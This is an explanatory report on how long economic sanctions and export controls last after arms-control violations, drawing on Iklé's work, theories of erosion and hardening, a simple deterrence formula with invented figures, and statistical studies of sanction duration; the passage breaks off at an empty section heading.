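# How long sanctions and export controls last after a serious violation

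## What a lasting sanction is and how sanctions end

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, aid or travel that a state, a group of states or an international body places on another party in response to its conduct. Governments have used them against wars, terrorism, human rights abuses and breaches of arms control, such as a forbidden nuclear test or an illegal sale of weapons technology. Sanctions imposed after an arms control breach put pressure on the violator to undo it and warn others against doing the same. The strength of that warning depends heavily on how long the sanctions last. A state that expects them to end in two years will weigh two years of losses against a gain it may keep permanently.

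### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the problem its best-known form. At the start of 1961, governments were debating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the debate was about whether inspectors could reliably detect a violation. Iklé (1961), in *After Detection*, asked what would happen once a violation was detected. He argued that a government will cheat, however good the inspectors are, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960), which he wrote the year before at RAND, an American research institute, held that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. It then examined the possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the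 injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further.

Fred Iklé saw a role for economic and political sanctions but was not hopeful about them, according to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001). He expected sanctions to move cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he expected governments to have trouble keeping them up. The injured country might not want to jeopardise "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". It loses trade or cooperation on other matters for as long as the sanctions last, and they cannot undo a nuclear test. Iklé also thought public memory was too short to keep up the pressure. He thought international organisations might help sustain the will to punish, but that a clever violator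 could exploit their weaknesses.

Iklé drew his distinction between restoring and punishing for military measures, but it also matters a good deal for sanctions. If the worst that can follow a breach is a return to the situation before the agreement, the violator risks very little, because it gains if it isn't caught and breaks even if it is. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response has to leave the violator worse off than if it had kept its word, which also burdens the injured country with higher defence spending and a sharper arms competition. The National Interest's *Nuclear Power Must Not Lead to Nuclear Bombs* restates the standard for nuclear treaties, which is that would-be violators must expect to be detected and to end up worse off than when they started.

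Roberts asked whether this pessimism still held forty years later, and he counted nine changes since then. Some should make penalties easier to sustain. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own inspectors or review conferences. Governments could rely more on joint sanctions and less on unilateral ones, and they had learned to aim sanctions at particular companies in the weapons trade. Roberts also reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States during the North Korean nuclear crisis of the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in persuading the North Korean leadership. Gallucci was judging his own negotiation, so his testimony deserves somewhat less weight.

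Other changes made enforcement harder. The injured party is obvious in a treaty between two superpowers, but when a member of a larger treaty cheats, most of the other members may lose nothing. Middle Eastern parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Roberts suspected that some governments found it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to accept it and have to join in the punishment. He concluded that the setting had changed fundamentally since 1961 but that the problem had hardly changed. He found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime.

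A later study backs up Iklé's reason for expecting sanctions to falter. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, put the same twelve questions to four violations:

- Germany's evasion of the disarmament clauses of the Versailles Treaty
- a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences
- Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors after 1991
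- North Korea's nuclear programme

In every case except the radar, the violator generally had far more at stake than the enforcers. Britain and France were tired of enforcing Versailles by 1927. After a few years, several members of the UN Security Council wanted to resume normal and profitable relations with Iraq. The radar dispute is the only one that ended peacefully with the violation undone. The United States was the sole enforcer in that dispute, and it insisted for over six years that the radar come down. Koch and colleagues doubt that America's allies would have insisted for so long if they had been parties to the treaty.

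The study covers only four cases and acknowledges that a sample of violations is a skewed guide to deterrence, because it omits states that considered cheating and decided against it. Enforcers' responses also ranged from diplomatic complaints to invasion, so only some of the evidence concerns sanctions. Still, the cases suggest an explanation close to Iklé's, that enforcers relent when they have less at stake in the breach than the violator does.

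### Senders, targets and serious violations

In research on sanctions, the sender is the party that imposes a sanction and the target is the party it is imposed on. Vlasova, in *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them*, starts from a 2007 definition by Andreas Lowenfeld in which both are mainly states, and notes that scholars have since widened it. A sender may now also be an international or regional organisation, and a target may be a company or a person. An export control is a rule that bans the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. It counts as a sanction when a government adopts it in response to something the buyer did.

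"Serious violation" is harder to define. In practice it means a breach of a treaty, binding resolution, law or widely held norm that senders judge grave enough to punish, and that judgement is political. Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains that arms control specialists use "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for deciding, at the political level, whether a party is complying. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has no agreed definition of non-compliance. According to VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, the agency's governing bodies have never sought one, presumably to keep room for unusual cases, and a 2022 glossary with no legal status defines non-compliance only as a state's violation of its obligations under its inspection agreement.

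This vagueness affects how long a sanction lasts, because a sender that has grown tired of it can decide that the breach was less serious than it first seemed, without disputing any facts. Senders can also punish conduct that breaks no treaty. India and Pakistan were not parties to the NPT when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but the United States still sought economic penalties.

Export controls raise a further difficulty, because many of them are precautions rather than penalties. Governments impose a penalty in response to a breach, but they take a precaution because of what the buyer might do with the goods, whether or not the buyer has broken any rule. Refusing to sell missile parts to a rival that has never been accused of anything is a precaution. The two may look identical to an exporter, but they end for different reasons. A penalty comes with a demand, at least in principle,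 and the target can end it by meeting the demand. A precaution lasts as long as the sender fears how the buyer would use the goods, which could be decades, and the buyer may be unable to change that. So a precaution that lasts thirty years is poor evidence that governments can sustain a penalty for that long.

Some measures don't fit clearly into either category. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to sell certain chemicals to states that haven't joined. Roberts describes this as a penalty, although those states have broken no promise. A government may also tighten an existing control after a breach, then keep the tighter version for unrelated reasons.

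### How a sanction stops working

Sanctions end most visibly when a legislature, a ministry or the Security Council formally repeals them or lets them lapse on a date set in advance by a sunset clause.

A government can also stop applying a sanction more quietly by issuing a waiver, which leaves the sanction in the law. In the mid-1990s Republicans in the US Congress favoured statutes that required penalties for transfers that helped others acquire nuclear weapons or missiles. New Paradigms Forum's *On Sanctions … and Iran* notes that these laws allowed waivers, although they were nominally mandatory. Licensing can have the same effect with even less publicity. When a ban allows exceptions by licence, its strictness depends on the officials who handle the applications, and they can refuse nearly all of them one year and approve nearly all of them the next.

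Enforcement can also weaken while the rules stay the same, as when customs officers stop opening crates or prosecutors stop bringing cases. When many states share responsibility for enforcement, some may never start. Carnegie Endowment (2010) observes that smaller powers would feel inhibited from sanctioning a great power. Powerful states can also protect a smaller target. When Britain, France and Germany moved in 2025 to bring back UN sanctions on Iran, RUSI's *Snapback* warned that the split among the Security Council's permanent members would reassure Iran, and anyone inclined to help it evade the sanctions, that it had protectors.

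People usually evade sanctions through a third country, where a firm outside the sanctions buys the goods and ships them on to the target. In *What Are “Snapback Sanctions” and What Comes Next?*, the American advocacy group J Street gives the example of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that reach Iran through countries such as Malaysia. This trade was already illegal under American law, and J Street expected the United States to remain mainly responsible for stopping it even after the UN measures returned.

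Finally, the target can adapt by finding other suppliers, learning to make the goods at home or doing without them. The sanction's effect can then shrink even if the sender enforces it fully, which is what Iklé meant by a violator that can "absorb" the reaction.

Most of these routes leave the law untouched, so it helps to measure a sanction's legal life separately from its bite. Its legal life is the time from its imposition to its formal end. Its bite is the loss it causes the target at a given time, whatever the law says. Suppose a country buys $100 million of machine tools a year from a neighbour, and the neighbour bans the sales after a breach. Sales stop in the first year. The ban remains in law for ten years, but in the second year officials begin to grant licences, and trade returns to 80% of its old level and stays there.

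The ban's legal life is therefore ten years. It blocks $100 million of sales in the first year and $20 million in each of the next nine, for a total of $280 million. A ban without exceptions would have blocked $1 billion over the same ten years, and $300 million if the neighbour had repealed it after three. Someone who recorded only the dates of imposition and repeal would rate the ten-year ban with exceptions as more than three times as durable as the three-year strict ban, although it blocked less trade.

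Even blocked sales are only a rough measure of how much a sanction hurts the target country. If the country can buy similar tools elsewhere for 10% more, it loses little beyond the extra money and some time.

### Compliance and capitulation

A sanction may also end because the target did what the sender asked, which is a compliance ending. Vlasova's clearest example is South Africa, where senders lifted their sanctions all at once after the government had dismantled apartheid, released political prisoners such as Nelson Mandela and opened the way to democratic elections. In a sender capitulation, the sender ends the sanction even though the target has not complied.

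This report counts sanctions as eroding only when the sender capitulates, or when it grants waivers and licences while the target carries on as before. These outcomes can encourage future violators, because they show that a state can endure sanctions for a while and keep what it broke the rules to get, such as a nuclear weapon. Sanctions that end in compliance don't set that precedent, because the violator has to give up what it gained.

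A sanction's force also depends partly on the prospect of relief, since a target that expects none has little reason to comply. In the 1990s, American leaders signaled that the sanctions on Iraq would end only when Saddam Hussein left power, even if inspectors declared the country free of banned weapons. Roberts thought this stance deepened America's isolation in the Security Council. Such a sanction may last a long time, but its duration is little evidence that it is a good way to get a state to disarm.

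Actual endings can be hard to classify. Vlasova lists humanitarian crises, in Syria and Iraq, among the reasons senders have granted relief, and such relief can come without any concession from the target government. She also points out that the goals of a long-running sanction tend to change, so a target might meet the first year's demands and find that others have replaced them. Sometimes the sender does not know whether the target has complied. Koch and colleagues recount that after the 2003 invasion, American and allied forces discovered that Iraq had got rid of virtually all its banned weapons, most of the undeclared ones soon after the 1991 war, but without letting inspectors confirm it. Iraq had met much of the demand to disarm but was still breaching its duty to prove its disarmament.

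Even when a sanction ends because the target complied, pressure may not have caused the compliance. The Soviet Union conceded the Krasnoyarsk case under Mikhail Gorbachev, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it might have resisted longer under another leader.

### Fading too soon, or never ending

One complaint about sanctions is that they fade too soon. A former Reagan administration official made this case in the Wall Street Journal's *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up*, written while President Obama was seeking a nuclear deal with Iran. Obama had said that he could restore relaxed sanctions if Iran cheated, but the official thought history suggested otherwise. The official argued that leaders of democracies present an agreement to their voters as an achievement, so they don't want to find violations of it. When they can't ignore a violation, they call the evidence inconclusive,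 and when the evidence is conclusive, they play down the offence.

His examples include the German remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936, which no treaty party resisted, and the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, where he says Reagan saw no good option except to complain. The second example is weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union agreed to destroy the radar after six years of complaints.

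The other complaint is that sanctions are almost impossible to lift. Vlasova gives several reasons. The sender's own losses mount over the years, and leaders become reluctant to write them off. Lifting a failed sanction looks like surrender, which is risky at home if voters support the sanction and damages the sender's reputation abroad as an enforcer. When several senders are involved, they have to act together, but their interests seldom align. As evidence, she cites the Global Sanctions Data Base, which catalogues 1,325 cases since 1950. In it, the number of active sanctions has increasingly exceeded the number newly imposed. This doesn't prove that sanctions are hard to lift, because the number of active sanctions grows whenever more are imposed than end. That can happen during a boom in new sanctions even if each one is fairly short.

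Both complaints can be true of the same sanction if it stays legally in force for a long time but puts pressure on its target only briefly. The complaints also concern different decisions, since keeping a sanction in place takes less political effort than bringing back one that has lapsed.

Iran's case later tested the newspaper's prediction. The United States restored its own sanctions after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal, and according to J Street, Iran stopped carrying out its obligations only after that. The UN sanctions returned, at least in law, in 2025 through snapback, a rule by which lifted sanctions come back unless a vote stops them. But RUSI expected disunity among the great powers to seriously undermine the material impact of the UN measures, and the Washington Institute thought they might add only limited economic pressure.

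## Why sanctions might weaken or harden with time

A sanction changes who profits from trade with the target. Some of those who lose money will fight the sanction, and some of those who gain will defend it. Theories of why sanctions weaken or harden are mostly about which group gets its way and how that changes over time.

### Exporters, allies and substitutes

Sanctions might weaken because the exporters they hurt lobby against them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban costs ten firms $1 billion a year and gives a country of 100 million people security worth $2 billion a year. The country gains overall, but each firm loses $100 million and each citizen gains only $20, so the firms are far more likely to lobby against the ban than citizens are to defend it. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, expects this pressure to grow. If the target hasn't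 changed its conduct after a few years, exporters can also argue that the ban has failed, and they can join forces with firms that trade elsewhere but dislike restrictions in general. American businesses formed such a coalition, USA*Engage, in 1997.

Sanctions can weaken without being repealed if officials don't enforce them. Bapat and Kwon (2014), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, modelled a government deciding whether to enforce a sanction against its own firms. Strict enforcement can leave those firms less competitive than their foreign rivals, so the government often has a reason to be lenient. In the model, sanctions are more likely to succeed when the sanctioning country's firms hold a moderate share of the target's market. Presumably firms with a tiny share have little to withhold, and a government whose firms have a very large share is reluctant to make them give it up. The model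 also predicts that governments will tend to impose sanctions only when conditions don't favour success.

It is less clear how much exporters' losses matter in practice. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, reviewed the quantitative research and concluded that sanctions usually have small and short-lived effects on the sender. If exporters soon find other customers, they may lobby hardest in the first year or two and then lose interest, the reverse of what Drezner expects. The review also reports that senders are less likely to lift financial and travel sanctions, possibly because these cost them so little, which would fit the idea that lost trade drives repeal.

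A government that sanctions alongside others is also tempted to sell while the others hold back. Suppose two countries could supply the target. Each could earn $3 billion by selling. Each also values every country's restraint, including its own, at $2 billion, because it adds to the pressure on the target. If both hold back, each gains $4 billion. If only one sells, it gains $5 billion ($3 billion in profit and $2 billion from the other's restraint), while the other gains $2 billion. If both sell, each gains $3 billion. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each does better by selling, whatever the other does, yet both would gain more by holding back together. Both therefore sell. Drezner thinks the temptation is strongest in large coalitions, where a lone seller can earn more, each member matters less and cheating is harder to spot.

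He distinguishes smuggling by private traders from backsliding, in which a government openly resumes trade. Smuggling can lead to backsliding, because it enriches people outside the government's control and gives the government a reason to legalise trade it can't stop. Backsliding is the greater danger to a coalition. Governments are more willing to take part when many others do, so one departure can lead to several more.

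Drezner's example is President Carter's embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their sales and not to exploit the American ban. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina pulled out. Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after he took office.

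Coalitions don't always fall apart like this. *Instrumental or Symbolic?* (Walentek 2019) argues that states can hold them together through repeated dealings and reputation, since a government that sells to the target now may find fewer partners for its own sanctions later. The leading sender can also threaten reluctant states or pay them to take part. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) argues that these threats and promises must be credible, and that the leading sender risks more embarrassment from breaking them if it has chosen costly sanctions or worked through an international institution.

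Drezner gives international organisations an even larger role. They can reassure each member that the others are holding firm, pass payments to wavering states (as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq), and give leaders an excuse to resist their own exporters. He finds that without that support, a coalition does worse than a single determined sender, because the target expects it to break up and waits. Coalitions on this scale are rare. The leading sender had no cooperation in 61 of the 110 cases he tabulates and significant cooperation in only ten, so backsliding by allies can't explain why most sanctions end.

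Meanwhile the target looks for substitutes. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, describes how Italy coped with League of Nations sanctions after invading Ethiopia in 1935. The League left out oil, the commodity that mattered most. Italy stockpiled goods, diverted its exports, promoted self-sufficiency and asked citizens to donate their gold wedding rings. League members eventually gave up enforcing the sanctions. Gradual escalation makes this adaptation easier because each mild round gives the target time to prepare for the next. A country can even prepare before being sanctioned, as Germany did in the 1930s when it saw what the League might do.

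Third countries can help a sanctioned country by buying what the sender refuses to buy, often at a discount. But the sender can pressure them too. According to one estimate that Felbermayr and colleagues cite, Cuba has lost more from the trade that other countries gave up because of American sanctions than from the direct loss of trade with the United States. Whether and how fast a sanction weakens therefore depends partly on how much the sender is willing to quarrel with countries that have done nothing wrong.

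Governments also lose interest, which Iklé blamed on short public memories. Roberts adds that multilateral enforcement depends on a few especially interested states pushing for it, and that the United States, the one state generally able to mobilise international institutions, took at best an occasional interest in them. A new crisis can also give a government a reason to forgive a violator, for example if it suddenly needs the violator's airfields or its vote at the UN. This can end a sanction within weeks, while lobbying and substitution mostly weaken it over years.

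### Who gains from a long sanction

The theory of hardening starts from the same domestic politics. *Ending Economic Sanctions* (Dorussen and Mo 2001) treats the end of a sanction as part of a bargain between two governments over a disputed policy. A government can strengthen its position by tying itself to groups at home that care about the policy. If it later gives way, those groups punish it politically, which political scientists call an audience cost. A government can also win support by deciding who gets the side payments that a sanction makes possible. Economists call the pursuit of such gains rent-seeking.

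Both strategies make a deal harder to reach, but they get a government better terms if there is one. Dorussen and Mo tested this on sanctions that began between 1914 and 1990 and found clear evidence that these strategies affect how long sanctions last.

Sanctions can benefit some industries by protecting them from foreign competition. If the sender bans imports from the target, its own producers lose a competitor, and if it bans exports to the target, producers in the target country do. Felbermayr and colleagues report an estimate that trade sanctions on Iran raised output in some branches of its farming by up to 30%. That growth helped Iran to absorb the sanctions, but it may also have meant that some farmers would lose money if the sanctions ended, and so had little reason to press their government for concessions. Felbermayr and colleagues also point out that American oil producers can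 gain when the target is a rival oil producer such as Iran or Russia. They raise the possibility that governments impose some sanctions for commercial reasons but give other reasons in public.

A sanction set by ordinary statute also stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it, and opponents of repeal can accuse anyone who joins that majority of rewarding a violator. Exporters have the strongest reason to seek repeal, but some may already have licences, and a firm that has regained its sales has little reason to pay for lobbying. Granting licences can therefore keep a sanction in law for longer while weakening its effect, whereas a strict ban may provoke a campaign that ends it. If the statute has a sunset clause, the sanction's supporters must instead find a majority to renew it.

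Coalitions can harden too, because senders often agree on a sanction by appealing to a shared principle and then can't settle for less without breaking their agreement. In late 1990, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait except for two strategic islands. Drezner argues that the coalition had to refuse, whatever the offer's merits, because it had united around the principle that no state may seize another's territory. He tested whether this rigidity generally explains why multilateral sanctions fail, but his results pointed to weak enforcement instead.

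### Changes of leader

If sanctions last because leaders have tied themselves to particular supporters, a new leader with different supporters should find them easier to end. McGillivray and Stam (2004), in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, tested a theory of this kind on 47 sanctions. They found that a change of leader was strongly related to the end of a sanction in nondemocratic states, whether the state was the sender or the target, but found no relation in democracies. One plausible reason is that a new dictator may owe his position to entirely different supporters, while a newly elected leader has to please much the same electorate as the last one.

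Forty-seven sanctions is a small sample, and the pattern has exceptions. Reagan lifted the grain embargo, as he had promised during his campaign. A sanction may also end because a new ruler in the target state reversed the policy that provoked it, rather than because the sender gave in.

Still, the finding matters to a dictator considering a breach. If the senders are democracies, he shouldn't count on their next election to bring relief. Sanctions might be eased after he loses power, but that would be too late to help him.

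### The arithmetic of deterrence

A simple formula shows how much these forces matter to a state that is deciding whether to cheat:

Expected loss = p × c / (r + h + d)

Here p is the chance that others catch the violator and sanction it, and c is the sanction's initial cost to the violator, in dollars a year. The discount rate r measures how much less a future loss matters than a present one. The hazard rate h is the rate at which senders lift sanctions that are still in force, and d is the rate at which the sanction's yearly cost to the violator decays.

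The formula starts from a sanction that costs c every year forever. At a discount rate of 5%, that is as bad as losing twenty times c today, because a sum that large would earn c a year in interest. At a discount rate of r, the loss is therefore c divided by r. If there is a constant chance h each year that the sender lifts the sanction, later losses count for less because the sanction may be gone by then. This reduction compounds just as discounting does, so h is added to r in the denominator. If the yearly cost also shrinks at a steady rate d, the shrinkage compounds in the same way and adds d to the denominator. The violator bears this loss only if others catch and sanction it, so the result is multiplied by p, the probability that they do.

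The hazard rate, h, is easier to grasp as a median life, the time by which half of such sanctions have ended. If h is constant, the median life in years is about 0.693/h, so a median of six months means h is 1.386, and a median of ten years means h is 0.069. The figures below are invented, with p = 0.8, c = $10 billion a year and r = 0.05.

| Median legal life | Hazard rate (h) | Decay of bite (d) | Expected loss |
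|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.386 | 0 | $5.6 billion |
| Ten years | 0.069 | 0 | $67 billion |
| Ten years | 0.069 | 0.3 | $19 billion |
| Never lifted | 0 | 0.3 | $23 billion |

If the state would gain $20 billion by cheating, the six-month sanction falls far short of deterring it, while the ten-year sanction at full strength easily does. A median life of about two years would be just enough if the sanction kept its full strength. But with a d of 0.3, at which the sanction loses about a quarter of its remaining strength each year, the ten-year sanction costs the state only $19 billion, less than it would gain by cheating.

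When a sanction's effect decays that fast, keeping it in force longer adds very little. A sanction that is never lifted raises the expected loss by only about $4 billion compared with one that has a median duration of ten years. Halving the rate of decay to 0.15 while keeping the ten-year median raises it by about $11 billion. A sender with limited political capital would do better to use it for inspectors and pressure on third countries than for making repeal harder.

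The calculation should use the violator's own valuation of the losses and gains. A leader who expects to be out of office in a few years may care little about losses after that. At a discount rate of 30%, even the ten-year sanction with no decay has a present cost to him of only about $22 billion. The violation may also gain him something that no financial loss would offset, such as a weapon that he thinks will keep his regime in power.

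The violator also has to guess p, h and d from what happened to earlier violators, so the penalty for one breach affects the next. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that states that would give in to a sanction have good reason to give in when threatened with it, or never to commit the breach, so many of the sanctions we see fall on states that had already decided to bear them. Their review cites a study in which targets changed their policies in more than half of cases when it counted threats as well as imposed sanctions.

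### Penalties that cannot end

By the formula alone, the best penalty is one that never ends, but such a penalty gives a violator no reason to give up its gain after the breach. A violator already under the undecayed ten-year sanction faces about $84 billion in further losses, so it should be willing to surrender a $20 billion gain to end them. If surrender wouldn't end the sanction, it may as well keep the $20 billion. Iacoviello, drawing on a 1992 model by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers, argues that a target in this position will invest in adaptation and evasion instead. In the formula, a sender that reduces h to zero may therefore increase d.

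The usual reply is to tie relief to stated conditions. The sender says exactly what the target must do, refuses to lift the sanction for anything less, and lifts it promptly once the target complies. The formula's single h is then replaced by two chances of relief, which should be close to zero without compliance and close to one after it. Iacoviello recommends stated conditions, but he notes that many recent measures, such as the limits on China's access to advanced chip-making technology, appear designed to last indefinitely whatever the target does.

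I think the reply works, with one large gap, which is Iklé's worry about violators who break even.

The violator in the example has a 20% chance of escaping punishment and keeping its $20 billion, which is worth $4 billion on average. If it is caught, it can return the gain and wait for relief. With an 80% chance of punishment and sanctions that cost it $10 billion a year, it breaks even on average if relief takes six months and profits if relief comes sooner. So conditional relief deters only if the violator faces a penalty beyond returning its gains, such as compensation or a minimum period under sanctions.

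When a breach can't be undone, as with a nuclear test, the conditions for lifting sanctions have to concern what the violator does next, such as dismantling equipment or admitting inspectors.

The target must also believe the promise of relief. The forces that harden sanctions make that promise less believable, because a president who can't get a repeal through the legislature can't credibly offer one. The audience costs that convince a target that the sender won't back down may also make it doubt that the sender will ever lift the sanctions.

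### What constant rates leave out

If the hazard rate is constant, a sanction that has lasted twenty years is as likely to end next month as one that began last week. Krustev and Morgan (2011), in *Ending Economic Coercion*, give reasons to doubt this. They argue that bargaining explains short episodes well, because two governments that can reach a deal have good reason to do so early, but that changes in domestic politics matter more in long ones. Their tests supported a role for both. A violator still under sanctions after the early negotiations may therefore be waiting for a political realignment, which could be a long way off.

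Averages over very different sanctions also mislead. Felbermayr and colleagues find that senders lift many sanctions quickly and keep a few for decades. Suppose half of all sanctions have the six-month median from the table, half have the ten-year median, and none weaken over time. The median for the whole group is then about 1.6 years. Using that median to set a single hazard rate in the formula gives an expected loss of about $17 billion, too little to deter a $20 billion breach. The true average loss is about $36 billion, because the long sanctions cause most of it. Neither figure is useful to a violator that can tell in advance which kind of sanction it will face.

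The formula also leaves out any losses after the sender lifts the sanction. Felbermayr and colleagues cite several studies in which trade, investment and growth stayed depressed afterwards. If the target's losses halved with each year after repeal instead of stopping at once, the expected loss from the six-month sanction would rise from $5.6 billion to about $16 billion. Some buyers stay away after repeal because they have signed contracts elsewhere, and some investors because they fear another round of sanctions.

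## Statistical studies of how long sanctions last

The hazard rates in the deterrence formula were invented. To estimate real ones, researchers track many sanctions using methods that medical statisticians developed to study how long patients survive. A sanction enters the study when a sender imposes it and leaves when the sender lifts it. If it is still in force when the study ends, researchers know only that it lasted at least until then, and they call the case "censored".

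### Unfinished cases

Averaging only the sanctions that have ended can understate how long sanctions last. Suppose senders impose ten sanctions in the same year. Six end after two years, and the other four are still running when the study closes after ten. The six that ended lasted two years on average, but the average for all ten would be 5.2 years even if the senders lifted the last four the next day.

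Looking only at the sanctions in force today leads to the opposite mistake. If senders imposed ten sanctions with this mix every year, then after a decade about 12 short sanctions and 40 long ones would be in force at any time. More than three-quarters of the sanctions in force would be long ones, although only 40% of those imposed are. This may be one reason sanctions look permanent to people who work from the current list.

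Researchers avoid both mistakes by counting year by year. For the third year, for example, they count the sanctions that reached the start of that year and calculate what share ended during it. A sanction still in force when the study closed, four years after it began, counts towards the first four years and then drops out. Multiplying the shares that survive each year up to a given point gives the proportion that last that long. The method assumes that censored sanctions resemble others of the same age, which is reasonable if they were censored only because the study closed.

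### Shorter sanctions, or only newer ones

The largest collection is the Global Sanctions Database, whose fourth release has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* describes the third release, which stops in 2022 and matches Vlasova's count. Studies that use different releases therefore draw on different lists of cases.

Felbermayr and colleagues report that 5.4% of the sanctions from the 1950s are still in force, a higher share than for any of the next three decades. Among sanctions that have ended, those from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, those from the 1960s nine years, and those from the 2010s only 2.7 years.

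The last of these averages is biased downward, so they exaggerate any decline in senders' patience. A sanction imposed in 2015 is included only if it ended within about nine years, whereas one imposed in 1955 has had almost seventy years to end. Even if every sanction since 1950 had the same constant hazard rate and a median life of ten years, by the end of 2023 the ended sanctions from the 1950s would have lasted nearly 14 years on average and those from the 2010s a little over four.

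Censoring could therefore explain much of the gap between 13 years and 2.7, but it can't easily explain the fall from 13 years in the 1950s to nine in the 1960s, because nearly all the sanctions from both decades have had time to end.

The mix of sanctions has changed too. Senders gave policy change as an objective in over 60% of cases in the 1950s and in under 10% by the 2020s. Complete trade embargoes covered 3% of the world's country pairs in the early 1990s but have covered less than 0.1% since 2003. The targets may also differ. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that large countries could once make smaller ones comply just by threatening sanctions, so few sanctions between them appear in the early record. They think such threats work less well now that small countries have more trading partners. Comparing decades therefore partly means comparing different measures against different countries.

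If all sanctions had the same constant chance of ending each year and a median duration of ten years, fewer than 1% of those from the 1950s would still be in force, rather than 5.4%. Some sanctions, such as those on North Korea, evidently belong to a group that senders rarely lift.

### Stated conditions and changing goals

How long a sanction lasts may depend partly on how the sender designs it. To study this, Attia and Grauvogel (2022) built a dataset on the termination of EU, UN, US and regional sanctions between 1990 and 2018. They used official documents, whereas earlier datasets relied on media reports. For each sanction, they recorded any expiry date, review clause or stated requirement for lifting it, and the steps the sender took to adapt or end it.

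Attia and Grauvogel (2021) count a separate case for each sender when several sanction the same target. This choice affects the average duration. If the UN lifts its sanctions on a country after three years, the EU after five and the United States after twenty, a researcher could record either one sanction lasting twenty years or three sanctions lasting about nine years on average.

Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions with clearly stated termination requirements tend to be shorter, which is consistent with Iacoviello's argument for stating conditions. But clear requirements may be easiest to write for narrow disputes, which would be quicker to settle anyway. The finding also concerns how soon sanctions end, regardless of whether the target complied. Clear conditions could shorten sanctions by speeding up compliance, or by giving a tired sender an excuse to lift them once the target has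 met most of the conditions.

Sanctions lasted significantly longer when the sender changed its goals or invested in monitoring. As Vlasova argued, new goals can prolong a sanction by changing what the target must do to end it. But a longer sanction also gives the sender more time to change its goals, which can produce the same correlation. If a sender has a 10% chance of changing its goals each year, it will do so at least once in 19% of two-year sanctions and 65% of ten-year ones, even if the change has no effect on duration. Researchers can guard against this by comparing sanctions whose goals have changed with sanctions of the same age whose goals have not yet changed.

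The monitoring result is just as ambiguous. Inspectors may prolong a sanction by finding breaches that the sender would otherwise have missed, or senders may pay for inspectors mainly when they already expect a long dispute. Hiring inspectors makes a sanction last longer only if the first explanation is right.

### Compliance and capitulation, counted separately

A violator that hopes to outlast a sanction needs to know how often senders give up. Most earlier studies treated all endings alike, so a factor that doubled the chance of capitulation and halved the chance of compliance might seem to have little effect on duration. More recent studies use a "competing risks" model, in which each year a sanction can continue, end because the target complied, or end because the sender capitulated.

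*The termination of international sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) found that compliance by the target and capitulation by the sender have different causes. Targets were more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics volatile. Senders were more likely to capitulate when they were politically aligned with the target, or after a change in their own leadership. The finding on alignment supports the suspicion that governments forgive violators they need for other reasons.

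The finding on leadership is harder to reconcile with McGillivray and Stam, who found no such link in democracies, because Attia and colleagues studied American and EU sanctions, so their senders were democracies. But McGillivray and Stam had a small sample and could easily have missed an effect limited to capitulation. Attia and colleagues' result is more relevant to a violator that plans to keep its gains, and gives it some reason to wait for an election.

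*On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Caetano, Galego and Caleiro, 2023) applied the same kind of model to 539 sanctions from the Global Sanctions Database that began between 1994 and 2018. Of the 362 that senders had ended by 2018, 76% ended in compliance, which the paper defined as a total success, a partial success or a negotiated settlement. It classified failures as capitulation.

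Their 2,459 yearly observations of 539 sanctions imply a rough hazard rate, the share of active sanctions that ended in a typical year, of 15%. If that rate were constant, the median sanction would last just under five years. But only about 3.5% of active sanctions ended in capitulation each year. If the violator never complied and capitulation were the only way sanctions could end, the median would be about 20 years. In the deterrence formula, with the same invented costs and assuming the sanctions' bite does not weaken over time, using the 3.5% rate instead of the 15% rate raises the expected loss from about $41 billion to about $94 billion.

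The estimate probably overstates deterrence, because the database's compilers rely on public documents and the sender's announcements, and a government that has given up would rather announce a partial success. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about such claims when a sanction ends after many years, since the sender's aims may have changed. A negotiated settlement may also leave the violator with much of what it gained. If the sender had in fact given up in a quarter of the "compliance" endings, the yearly rate would rise to about 6% and the median would fall to about 11 years.

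Even a correct label doesn't show that the sanction caused the compliance. *Evaluating the success of international sanctions* (2020) points out that this is hard to establish.

Using a method that accounts for sanctions that had not yet ended, Caetano and colleagues found that sanctions begun after 2000 were less likely to end in a given year than those begun from 1994 to 2000. This held for both kinds of ending. The low average duration for the 2010s is therefore poor evidence that senders now give up sooner.

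### Whose openness, and whose democracy

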